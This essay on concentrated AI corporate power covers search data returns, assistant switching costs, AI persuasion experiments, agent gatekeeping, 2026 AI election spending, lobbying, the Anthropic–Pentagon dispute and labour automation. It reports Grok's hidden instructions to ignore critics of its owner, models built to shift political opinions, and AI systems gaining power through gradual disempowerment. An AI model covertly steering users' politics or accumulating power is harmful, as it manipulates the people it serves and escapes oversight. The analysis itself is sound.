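The loop is weaker for assistants than for social media in at least one respect. People join Instagram because their friends are on it, but they don't benefit directly when a neighbour uses ChatGPT. The Autorité de la concurrence thinks this difference may help newcomers, but adds that a large user base can still attract software developers and advertisers, whose services may then make an assistant more useful.

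The advantage from user profiles depends heavily on how much extra data improves a product that already has plenty. The best evidence comes from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used the internal logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to measure how its results improved as it handled more queries. They judged the results by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on a result, for queries that were new to Bing.

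They found diminishing returns. The click-through rate rose with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in data produced the same improvement. If that improvement were one percentage point, for example, a search engine with 1 million queries would need 9 million more to gain the first point and another 90 million to gain the next. Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its click-through rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

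To test whether users would notice worse results, they also reversed the order of the ordinary search results on every page for one group of people using Bing. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size, though the true loss could have been as high as 9 points. If extra data improves quality only a little, and few users switch because of quality, data alone cannot explain Google's dominance. But the estimate from the logs requires strong assumptions, and the economists call it more speculative than their other findings.

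AI may not follow the same curve. A coding agent's logs record which long sequences of steps solved a problem and which failed, and a newcomer can't collect that data from the public web. So far, though, a shortage of user data has not stopped companies from entering the market. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Most of these developers are far behind the frontier, but the high cost of chips explains that at least as well as a lack of data does.

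### Why people stay with a default

Factors other than data may keep people using Google. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. They recorded the participants' searches through a browser extension, then randomly assigned them to different groups.

One group had to choose a search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Bing. If the effort of changing a setting had been keeping them on Google, far more should have switched.

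Another group received an offer of money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users, 58% accepted and switched. When they had to choose again at the end, without payment, 33% of them stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. They had preferred Google partly because they had never properly tried Bing.

Users in a third group accepted $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, then heard nothing more about it. Two months later, 46% of them were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

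From these results, the economists estimate that about a third of users persistently pay no attention to the choice. If nobody were inattentive or mistaken about quality, Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11% to 24%, which would still leave Google far ahead. Three of the five economists have worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation, so any bias could favor either company.

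The findings about defaults probably carry over to assistants, especially those that come with a phone. Ignorance of the alternatives may matter less, because free versions make it easy to try several. The finding that switching costs were negligible carries over least well. A person can switch search engines within a minute because a search engine needs hardly any teaching, but someone who has worked with an assistant for a year would have to teach a new one much of what the old one had learned.

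### The cost of teaching a new assistant

Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $5 a month more to a user than her present one. She would need 10 hours to teach it what the old one has stored, such as her current projects, her children's allergies and how she likes her emails written. If she values her time at $20 an hour, switching costs her $200, which she would recover only after 200 ÷ 5 = 40 months. Leads in frontier AI last a few months, so she would be unwise to switch for one, even though the rival is better.

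Her present company could exploit this. If she expects to use an assistant for two more years, the $200 is equivalent to $8.33 a month. The rival's advantage offsets $5 of that, so the company could raise its price by up to $3.33 a month before she had a financial reason to leave. A new customer has nothing to lose and can pick the better product. Companies therefore have reason to offer new customers low prices and recover the money later from established ones.

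What a company has learned about one user gives that person a reason to stay even if a rival's product is better, because the rival starts without that knowledge. Learning from all users gives the company with the most users a better product, but it doesn't create this problem, because nobody has a reason to stay once a rival's product is better.

The result in the example depends on the 10 hours. If the user could transfer her history in half an hour, the move would cost $10, which she would recover in two months. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, Anthropic began promoting a tool for this in March 2026. The user pastes a ready-made request into her old assistant, asking what it has stored about her, and copies the reply into Claude. Gemini has offered something similar in France since May.

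Such tools are a serious answer to the fear of being locked in, but they have limits. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that the old assistant's maker could block them by instructing the assistant to refuse. They also work better for switching completely than for using several assistants at once, because the copies soon differ. And a company gains by helping users switch to its assistant but loses by helping them leave. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life*, an opinion piece, accuses AI companies of gathering as much personal information as they can while trying to stop users from taking it elsewhere.

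Many people avoid the problem by using several assistants. The Autorité de la concurrence found that consumers and businesses often do this, partly because the basic versions are free and partly because some agents specialise. A person can teach a new assistant gradually while still using the old one. This protection would weaken if each person came to rely on a single agent for everything.

Businesses probably find it harder to switch AI agents than consumers do. They have to retrain staff, connect the new agent to their software and get approval from their security departments, and some have signed contracts lasting several years. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* makes the same point about firms that have adapted their data and working methods to one supplier's ecosystem. Little of this involves personal profiles, which suggests that the first half of the premise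 overstates their importance. Allcott and colleagues measured what people lose when they change search engines, but no experiment has yet done the same for AI assistants.

### Whether a profile makes people easier to persuade

A company that knows someone's worries and loyalties might be able to choose the argument most likely to persuade them. Amodei had this in mind when he compared TikTok with an agent that had spent years getting to know someone. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this by giving some models information about the people they were meant to persuade.

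*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, which consisted of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Those in the treatment groups discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

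An average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, was still there a month later. Knowing about the person contributed very little to this, as a comparison with other ways of making a model more persuasive shows:

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
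| Using ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting its replies with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation, and none added more than one point in any experiment. On average, personalisation contributed less than a twentieth of a conversation's effect.

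A better-known result seems to contradict this. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, which in some debates received basic facts about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites their finding as proof that personalisation is decisive, reporting that it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That increase would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to about 64%.

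But the 81.2% figure compares a personalised GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of knowing the opponent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the comparison correctly and adds that other large studies found little benefit from targeting individuals once a model already had a strong general prompt. Isolating the effect of personal information requires comparing the same model with and without it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The experiment in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cannot isolate that effect either, because every persuasive model in it received personal information.

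Models can persuade well without a user profile. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments and found that they shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements made by people. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok consistently the least.

These results undermine the claim that personal data gives AI companies a special power over opinion. The companies may still have power over opinion, but it would come from controlling a persuasive model that many people consult, and they could use it on people they know nothing about. Whether owners actually steer what their models say is a separate, political question.

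The power to persuade is also less exclusive than a store of private data would be. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small open model that can run on a laptop. This made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could do the same. Among frontier models, however, the biggest gains came from training methods that only the developers control, and the researchers warn that this could concentrate power further.

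Profiles may still matter, because the models in these experiments had at most a person's opinion, a written explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant may gather thousands of details over years, and people may come to trust it more than they would ever trust a stranger in a survey. But a person's own explanation of their view is surely among the most useful things a persuader could have, and giving it to the models made almost no difference.

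A profile might also help a company decide whom to approach and when, rather than what to say. Experiments that assign people at random cannot detect that advantage. The headline effects, however, may be larger than they would be outside a study, because paid participants will sit through a dense political argument that most people would close after a minute.

### Agents as the gateway to everything else

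An assistant that acts for people can influence them without changing their minds. If someone asks an agent to book a hotel, the agent chooses which hotel gets the money. The user may have no strong preference and never look at the alternatives, much like the people who stayed with Bing because they forgot to switch back.

The idea that agents could become the single point of access to digital services goes back at least to *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (2024), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the American anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, warns about this prospect. Colville, who presents the report's argument, notes that all the major AI companies have released personal agents for consumers since the middle of the year. He thinks they want one assistant to replace dozens of apps, so that people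 shop, book holidays, read news and deal with the government through it.

A company that controlled such an assistant could charge merchants for access to customers, as app stores do now, and favour the sellers that pay it most. It could also help sellers charge each person the most that person would pay, a practice called surveillance pricing. For example, if the assistant has already booked someone's flight to a wedding, a hotel with access to that information could ask $140 for a $100 room. Personal data matters much more here than it did in the persuasion experiments, because the company only needs to know what the customer will pay and doesn't have to find a better argument.

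Colville also fears political coercion, since a company that controlled people's access to essential services could threaten to cut them off. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it would require an agent so dominant that people have no other way to reach their bank or doctor, and a government willing to tolerate the threat.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) traces the problem to the intermediary's interests. Companies that connect buyers with sellers, or people with one another, take something in return, often personal data or attention. An agent run by such a company may therefore serve the company's interests as well as the user's. The paper instead proposes agents that work only for their users, which would require independent models and broad public access to computing power.

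Colville accepts that the danger is smaller where users can easily change agents, because a company that treated them badly would lose them. The gateway argument therefore depends on how high the switching costs discussed above are. If people can use import tools to move an assistant's memory to a rival in half an hour, as advertised, the gatekeeper has much less power to mistreat them. ICLE, a law and economics think tank usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, stresses that competition among assistants is already intense.

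FitzGerald offers another objection in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. FitzGerald thinks it points to a future in which no single firm mediates everything a user does, though he also wants users to have a legal right to export their memories and chat histories from the leading agents.

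Exporting an assistant's memory transfers the stored data but not the assistant's access to other services. A rival that has imported someone's preferences may still be unable to read her messages or order from her usual shop. An essay in Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as the AI search firm Glean from using data in Slack, its workplace messaging service. In June 2026 the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competing assistants.

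AI Frontiers' *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* proposes shared technical standards as a way to keep such access open. It acknowledges that the best-known standard, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, gives an agent only the data that the company running a service chooses to expose. A company that provides a user's email, calendar and phone can give its own agent more data than it gives competitors' agents.

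Blocking other companies' agents also protects against a universal gatekeeper, since Amazon does not want Google or OpenAI to stand between it and its customers. The more likely danger is that a few large companies will each admit their own agent and obstruct the others. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have won large shares of the market without owning a phone operating system or an office suite.

In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence reported that less than 5% of traffic to French shopping sites came from AI agents, and that agents able to complete a purchase were not yet available in France. It thought the agents' share of traffic could approach 25% by 2030.

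## How company wealth becomes political power

The argument's third premise is that wealth on this scale buys political power. The best-known case for it is in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017), which describes how market power and political power reinforce each other.

Part of Zingales's explanation is that dominance makes a company's promises believable. Few American officials take bribes, but many hope for a well-paid job after leaving office, and they have little reason to please a company that may not survive to hire them. He notes that during the financial crisis, a job offer from Citigroup was worth little because the bank might have collapsed, while JPMorgan looked safe. Dominance also gives a company more to protect, since large profits tempt governments to take a share. If the company uses political power to keep rivals out, its profits grow and it can buy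 more political power. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that came to rule Florence. The East India Company used loans, lobbying and bribes to extend a 15-year trading monopoly to 233 years.

### What the loop would look like in AI

The loop is at work in AI only if companies ask for a particular decision and their request changes what officials decide. The decision must also shield the companies from competition and so add to the profits that pay for their next request.

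Many of the industry's political victories do little to protect the leading companies from challengers. In the 2025 budget, for example, the technology industry got research tax breaks it had sought for years, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), but any challenger that does research can claim them too.

The amount a company spends is a poor guide to its power. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, which was 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales suggests that such sums are small because the public is too disorganised to put up much opposition, and because officials may want to please a large company without being paid to. He therefore advises judging companies by what they get. This is reasonable, but it can make the theory that wealth becomes political power impossible to refute, if heavy spending is taken as a sign that a company is buying power and light spending as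 a sign that it already has it. The best evidence would be a decision that would have gone the other way without the company's efforts.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it acts independently of candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. Two rival networks spent most of it.

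Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group says it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the industry's political money, found $80.8 million in public filings and $37.6 million in spending. Unpaid pledges and an affiliate that does not have to name its donors may explain part of the gap between the two fundraising totals.

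Public First campaigns for stronger safeguards and has spent $23.3 million, by Citation Needed's count. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to Public First's parent organisation on the condition that none of it goes to elections, although a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up money for campaigning.

Meta separately put $65 million into four super PACs, which were especially active in states considering AI laws or limits on data centres, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

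These are some of the federal races that drew the most AI money, or in which the side it backed is instructive. The figures come from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores (Public First); over $8.1 million against him (Leading the Future) | Bores lost |
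| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
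| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her later (Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation) | Buckhout lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary (Public First) | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated him even though his side spent nearly twice as much, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

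After that fight, the networks avoided close contests. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

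### Why spending does not prove an effect

A donor that backs likely winners will have an impressive record whether or not its money matters. The clearest figures come from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks used as their model, which advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money given to a safe candidate may still buy gratitude or access, but election results don't show whether it does.

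Companies also have good reason to spend on campaigns that probably won't change the outcome. Suppose a proposed law would cost an industry $2 billion, and $50 million of campaign spending would cut the law's chance of passing by five percentage points. The spending would make a difference in only one case out of 20, but it would save the industry an average of $100 million (5% of $2 billion), twice what it cost.

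The money may have had an effect even in races where the spenders lost. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide against writing an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in any election result. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described punishing the sponsors of state AI rules as one aim of the spending.

Fear of the industry did not keep many candidates quiet in 2026. Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for this message and has an interest in calling it a success, but candidates usually test a message before paying to broadcast it. Stan reports that voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.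 Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped them in key races. It is hard to say how much it helped, because many other issues were on voters' minds.

Some donors pulled back before election day. Meta's groups refunded $25 million of the $65 million it had given them. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million because the first had been "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his retreat to pressure from OpenAI's own staff. Skilled employees whom a company cannot easily replace are thus a check on its political spending, at least as long as it needs them. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly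 not working.

### Lobbying and the override of state laws

Lobbying attracts less attention than election spending and may achieve more. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying. OpenAI spent $1.76 million, nearly seven times its 2023 total, and Anthropic spent $720,000. These figures exclude lobbying of state governments and money that companies give to trade associations.

The campaign to override state AI laws shows what such efforts can and can't achieve. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI developers from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Other companies and investors made similar requests. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The bill went further than OpenAI's proposal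 because it would have required nothing from developers in return.

The Senate softened the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband, then removed it by 99 votes to 1. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers. Amodei had also opposed the ban, so the industry wasn't united.

Supporters of the ban then turned to the president. In December 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states with the loss of broadband money and called for a national law. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, had championed the order. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the companies gained federal support in court but not the exemption they wanted. CNBC (2026) reported in July that Congress was still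 developing AI bills and that companies hoped their election spending would shape them.

The companies asked for a national override, and the House bill and the order both moved towards one. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused either, since many Republicans dislike regulation and might have acted without it. The Senate vote is easier to interpret because the question came up openly and on its own, and only one senator sided with the industry despite its money and access.

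An override also probably would not protect the leading companies from competition. Start-ups are less able than Google to afford lawyers for fifty states, so a light national rule might help newcomers most. Sacks made the opposite accusation against Anthropic, that it stoked fear to win regulations that would burden smaller rivals. Such a strategy would fit Zingales's loop. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most newcomers.

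### From influence to capture

A company has influence when its efforts change some of a government's decisions. In regulatory capture, which is more serious, a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. An influenced regulator may still rule against the company when the evidence is strong or the public is angry, but a captured one rarely does. To establish capture, critics would therefore have to show a pattern over many decisions, including some in which the industry's interests clearly conflicted with the public's.

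Zingales cites a study of American banks in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement against banks that lobbied. Lobbying may have protected those banks, though banks that lobby may also differ from others in ways that matter to regulators. In his best-known technology example, the Federal Trade Commission dropped its case against Google, although its staff had concluded that Google was unlawfully maintaining a monopoly. Employees of Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015.

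If that was capture, it did not last. Under a later administration, the Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and it won in court in 2024. The delay may still have been worth billions to Google.

Current American AI policy has some features of capture. In September 2026, technology executives including Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact under which the companies police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Meta also gave $5 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House, as Anastasakos reports, and Apple, Nvidia, Google and Palantir gave money too. Tech Oversight says the administration dropped investigations into technology companies after such gifts. The timing is suspicious, but it would look the same if an administration that disliked regulation had planned to drop the cases anyway.

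### Suppliers that governments cannot easily replace

A company can also gain power over a government that depends on its product. It can threaten to withdraw the product, and officials may hesitate to punish a supplier they need.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud computing programme worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In July 2025 it gave AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies at $1 for the first year. Such prices make sense if agencies will later find it as hard to switch providers as businesses do.

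The best examples of this kind of power come from rockets and satellites. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In June 2025, after Trump threatened to cancel his government contracts, Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts reportedly concluded that most were too important to cancel.

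SpaceX had no close substitute for much of this work, whereas the leading AI models can still substitute for one another. A developer might gain the kind of leverage Musk had if it got far ahead of its competitors, or if agencies built their systems around its agents and came to depend on them.

### Owners who alter what a model says

Language models can shift political opinions, so control of a popular one could be valuable. The best-documented attempts to use that control involve Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI.

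In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing them.

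Musk's own part is clearer in a change xAI made to Grok in July. In June he had complained that Grok was parroting the established media after it described right-wing political violence as more common than left-wing violence, and said he was working on it. xAI then instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction. The New York Times put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right by July, although some had moved to the left.

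An owner can therefore change a model's political answers quickly and cheaply, sometimes by adding a sentence to its instructions. Whether this changes anyone's vote is less certain. Grok's users noticed the clumsiest changes almost at once, and Grok was consistently the least persuasive model in the seven-model test of political persuasion. An owner could instead train a model to leave out certain facts or favour one side slightly, which outsiders would find much harder to detect. Users can consult another assistant, but this protects them only if they suspect bias in the first and the other owners don't share it.

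Governments try to steer models too. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The Chinese government requires chatbots to comply with its political censorship.

### When the government gives the orders

Export rules are the clearest example of a state commanding AI companies. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. *Artificial Intelligence* argues that export controls and industrial policy matter more than antitrust law at the top of the supply chain, because the key companies and materials there are under foreign or state control.

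Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump that July, and the government soon agreed to allow H20 sales again. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Each side had power over the other, since Nvidia had changed a national security policy and the government had obtained a share of the revenue.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the hardest case for the third premise, because the government set out to punish a leading developer. After signing its 2025 contract, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, after talks failed, Trump and Defense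 Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of them and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).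 The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

One can read this as evidence that states still control companies. An elected government decided how its armed forces would use a product, and a developer with frontier models, rich investors and political allies could not stop it. Many people who worry about corporate power would not want a private company to be able to veto lawful military operations, even if they approved of this refusal. The dispute also shows that a customer's dependence gives a supplier only limited power. The Pentagon was still removing Claude seven months later, so the change was not easy, but the department was willing to go through with it.

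The dispute can also be read as removing a check on the executive. Anthropic was asking for limits on what the government could do to citizens, and the California judge found that officials had punished it for criticising them. Competition normally restrains corporate power, but it worked in the government's favour because a rival was ready to take Anthropic's place. If a company that refuses loses its contract and is labelled a security risk, other suppliers have good reason to comply.

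The second reading seems closer to the truth. The government called Anthropic a security risk, which it did not need to do to choose another supplier. But the executive did not win everything. A judge struck down one designation, another judge dissented from the ruling on the second, and Anthropic remained free to sell Claude outside defence work. Courts checked both sides to some extent, and the companies' wealth seems to have had little effect on the outcome.

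AIER, a free-market research institute, criticises Zingales for overlooking that a government might control companies in practice without owning them. Zingales does recognise the danger of an overly strong state, and wants a balance in which neither the state nor companies dominate. He also distinguishes regimes where rulers hand out economic privileges from those where rich businessmen control the rulers. In his view the results are much the same, and a country can move from one to the other, as Russia did between Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin.

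Meta's $5 million for the ballroom could fit either kind of regime, since Meta may have been trying to buy favours or to avoid the treatment Anthropic received. The company might not distinguish sharply between the two. In both cases, Meta and the president would be dealing privately over matters that affect everyone. Congress could leave companies and the president less to bargain over by setting the rules itself. For example, a law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

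## Whether AI could make corporate dominance permanent

The argument's fourth premise is that AI weakens the checks that wore down earlier monopolies. The strong version of the concern depends on this premise, because most companies that dominated a market eventually lost their position or had to share their power.

### What ended earlier dominance

The American government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer market and dropped the case 13 years later. By then the personal computer had arrived, and Microsoft and Intel went on to earn most of the profits from it. New technology weakened IBM more than the lawsuit had. The courts were more effective against AT&T, which had dominated American telephone service for most of a century and agreed in 1982 to be broken up.

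Employees have limited companies' power by leaving to start competitors, or by staying and refusing to cooperate. In 1957 eight scientists and engineers left Shockley Semiconductor to found a competitor, and two of them later founded Intel. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, now one of its strongest rivals. Workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for six weeks in the winter of 1936–37, until the company recognised their union. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract for analysing military drone footage, and Google did not renew it.

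The East India Company is the most useful case because it had an army of more than 200,000. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, but the company still ruled much of India. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers mutinied, and the next year Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown.

AI threatens some of these checks more than others. Strikes, refusals and mutinies work only while a company needs people. Employees who leave are less of a threat if they no longer understand how the work is done. Rivals and new technology are less of a danger to the leading company if it also invents whatever comes next. The power of voters and courts doesn't depend on a company's need for workers, so AI would have to weaken it indirectly, by making governments rely less on the public or more on the company.

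Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, wrote *Extreme power concentration* for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She describes three ways automation could concentrate the power to get things done: AI could replace workers, small groups could gain huge AI workforces, and one developer's research could pull far ahead of everyone else's.

### When states and companies need fewer workers

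Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses a pair of equations to show why workers might lose their bargaining power. In the industrial economy,

Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital such as factories and equipment, L is human labour, and F is the rule by which capital and labour combine. Companies could build more factories quickly, but the number of workers grew slowly. Labour was therefore scarce, and in rich countries its pay rose about twentyfold, along with output. If AI and robots could do everything people can, the equation would become

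Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where M is the work done by machines. The plus sign means that machines can replace workers one for one.

Suppose 100 people do all the work in a small economy. If they all strike, work stops. If the owners add machines that do the work of another 900 people, the same strike removes a tenth of the labour. If the machines do the work of 99,900 people, the strike removes a thousandth, and the owners might hardly notice.

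Korinek's second equation describes an extreme case, and he gives several reasons why people might stay in demand for some time. Patients may want a human therapist, for example, and the law requires judges and company officers to be natural persons. In one of his scenarios, wages collapse after a burst of automation but later recover because some tasks still require people. Hadshar also thinks manual workers may gain leverage for a while if AI takes over office work first.

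Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to governments and call the result the "intelligence curse". Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, since people who work pay taxes. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, that reason would disappear. Officials might still hold elections but give more attention to the companies.

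The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of states that live off oil or diamonds to treat their people badly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar put oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a healthy democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. In that case, today's democracies might survive automation too. But Norway may also have avoided the curse because it depends less on oil, which would bode badly for democracies if nearly all their revenue eventually came from AI.

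The comparison with oil states gives more reason to fear unaccountable governments than to fear companies. In most oil states, the rulers control the oil company rather than the reverse. A government that relied on AI revenue might likewise take over the AI companies and ignore its citizens.

Voting may also protect people better than the intelligence curse implies. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the system to last. Hadshar accepts that values and ideology help to distribute political power, but does not want to rely on them, since most of the world's people do not live in democracies and beliefs could change quickly.

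Hadshar imagines Americans still voting, but in elections where candidates compete over the size of state handouts while a small group of company owners decides foreign policy and investment. People might accept this because they would be getting richer. Redistribution could prevent poverty without restoring the power people have when they can withhold their work.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader process called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles, without anyone having to seize power. As 80,000 Hours points out, AI systems could end up with the power in this scenario, so the argument is only partly about companies.

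### Small groups with large AI workforces

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone running an organisation this large has to persuade many people that its work is at least acceptable. A billionaire who wants more staff must also find people with the right skills, and once an organisation reaches a certain size, adding more of them no longer helps.

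Hadshar expects AI to remove most of these limits. A company could get more workers by running more copies of a model, as long as it had the computing power, and the copies would not quit in protest over a contract. Even if everyone had access to some AI, a company with the best models and the most chips would gain far more from it than an ordinary user. Companies could also turn money into labour more easily, and use that labour to make more money.

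Early evidence suggests that some researchers would trade colleagues for AI. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Giving up colleagues is easier in a survey than in practice. But if companies acted on such preferences, they would have fewer employees to exert the kind of pressure that OpenAI's staff did in 2026, which contributed to Greg Brockman's retreat from political spending.

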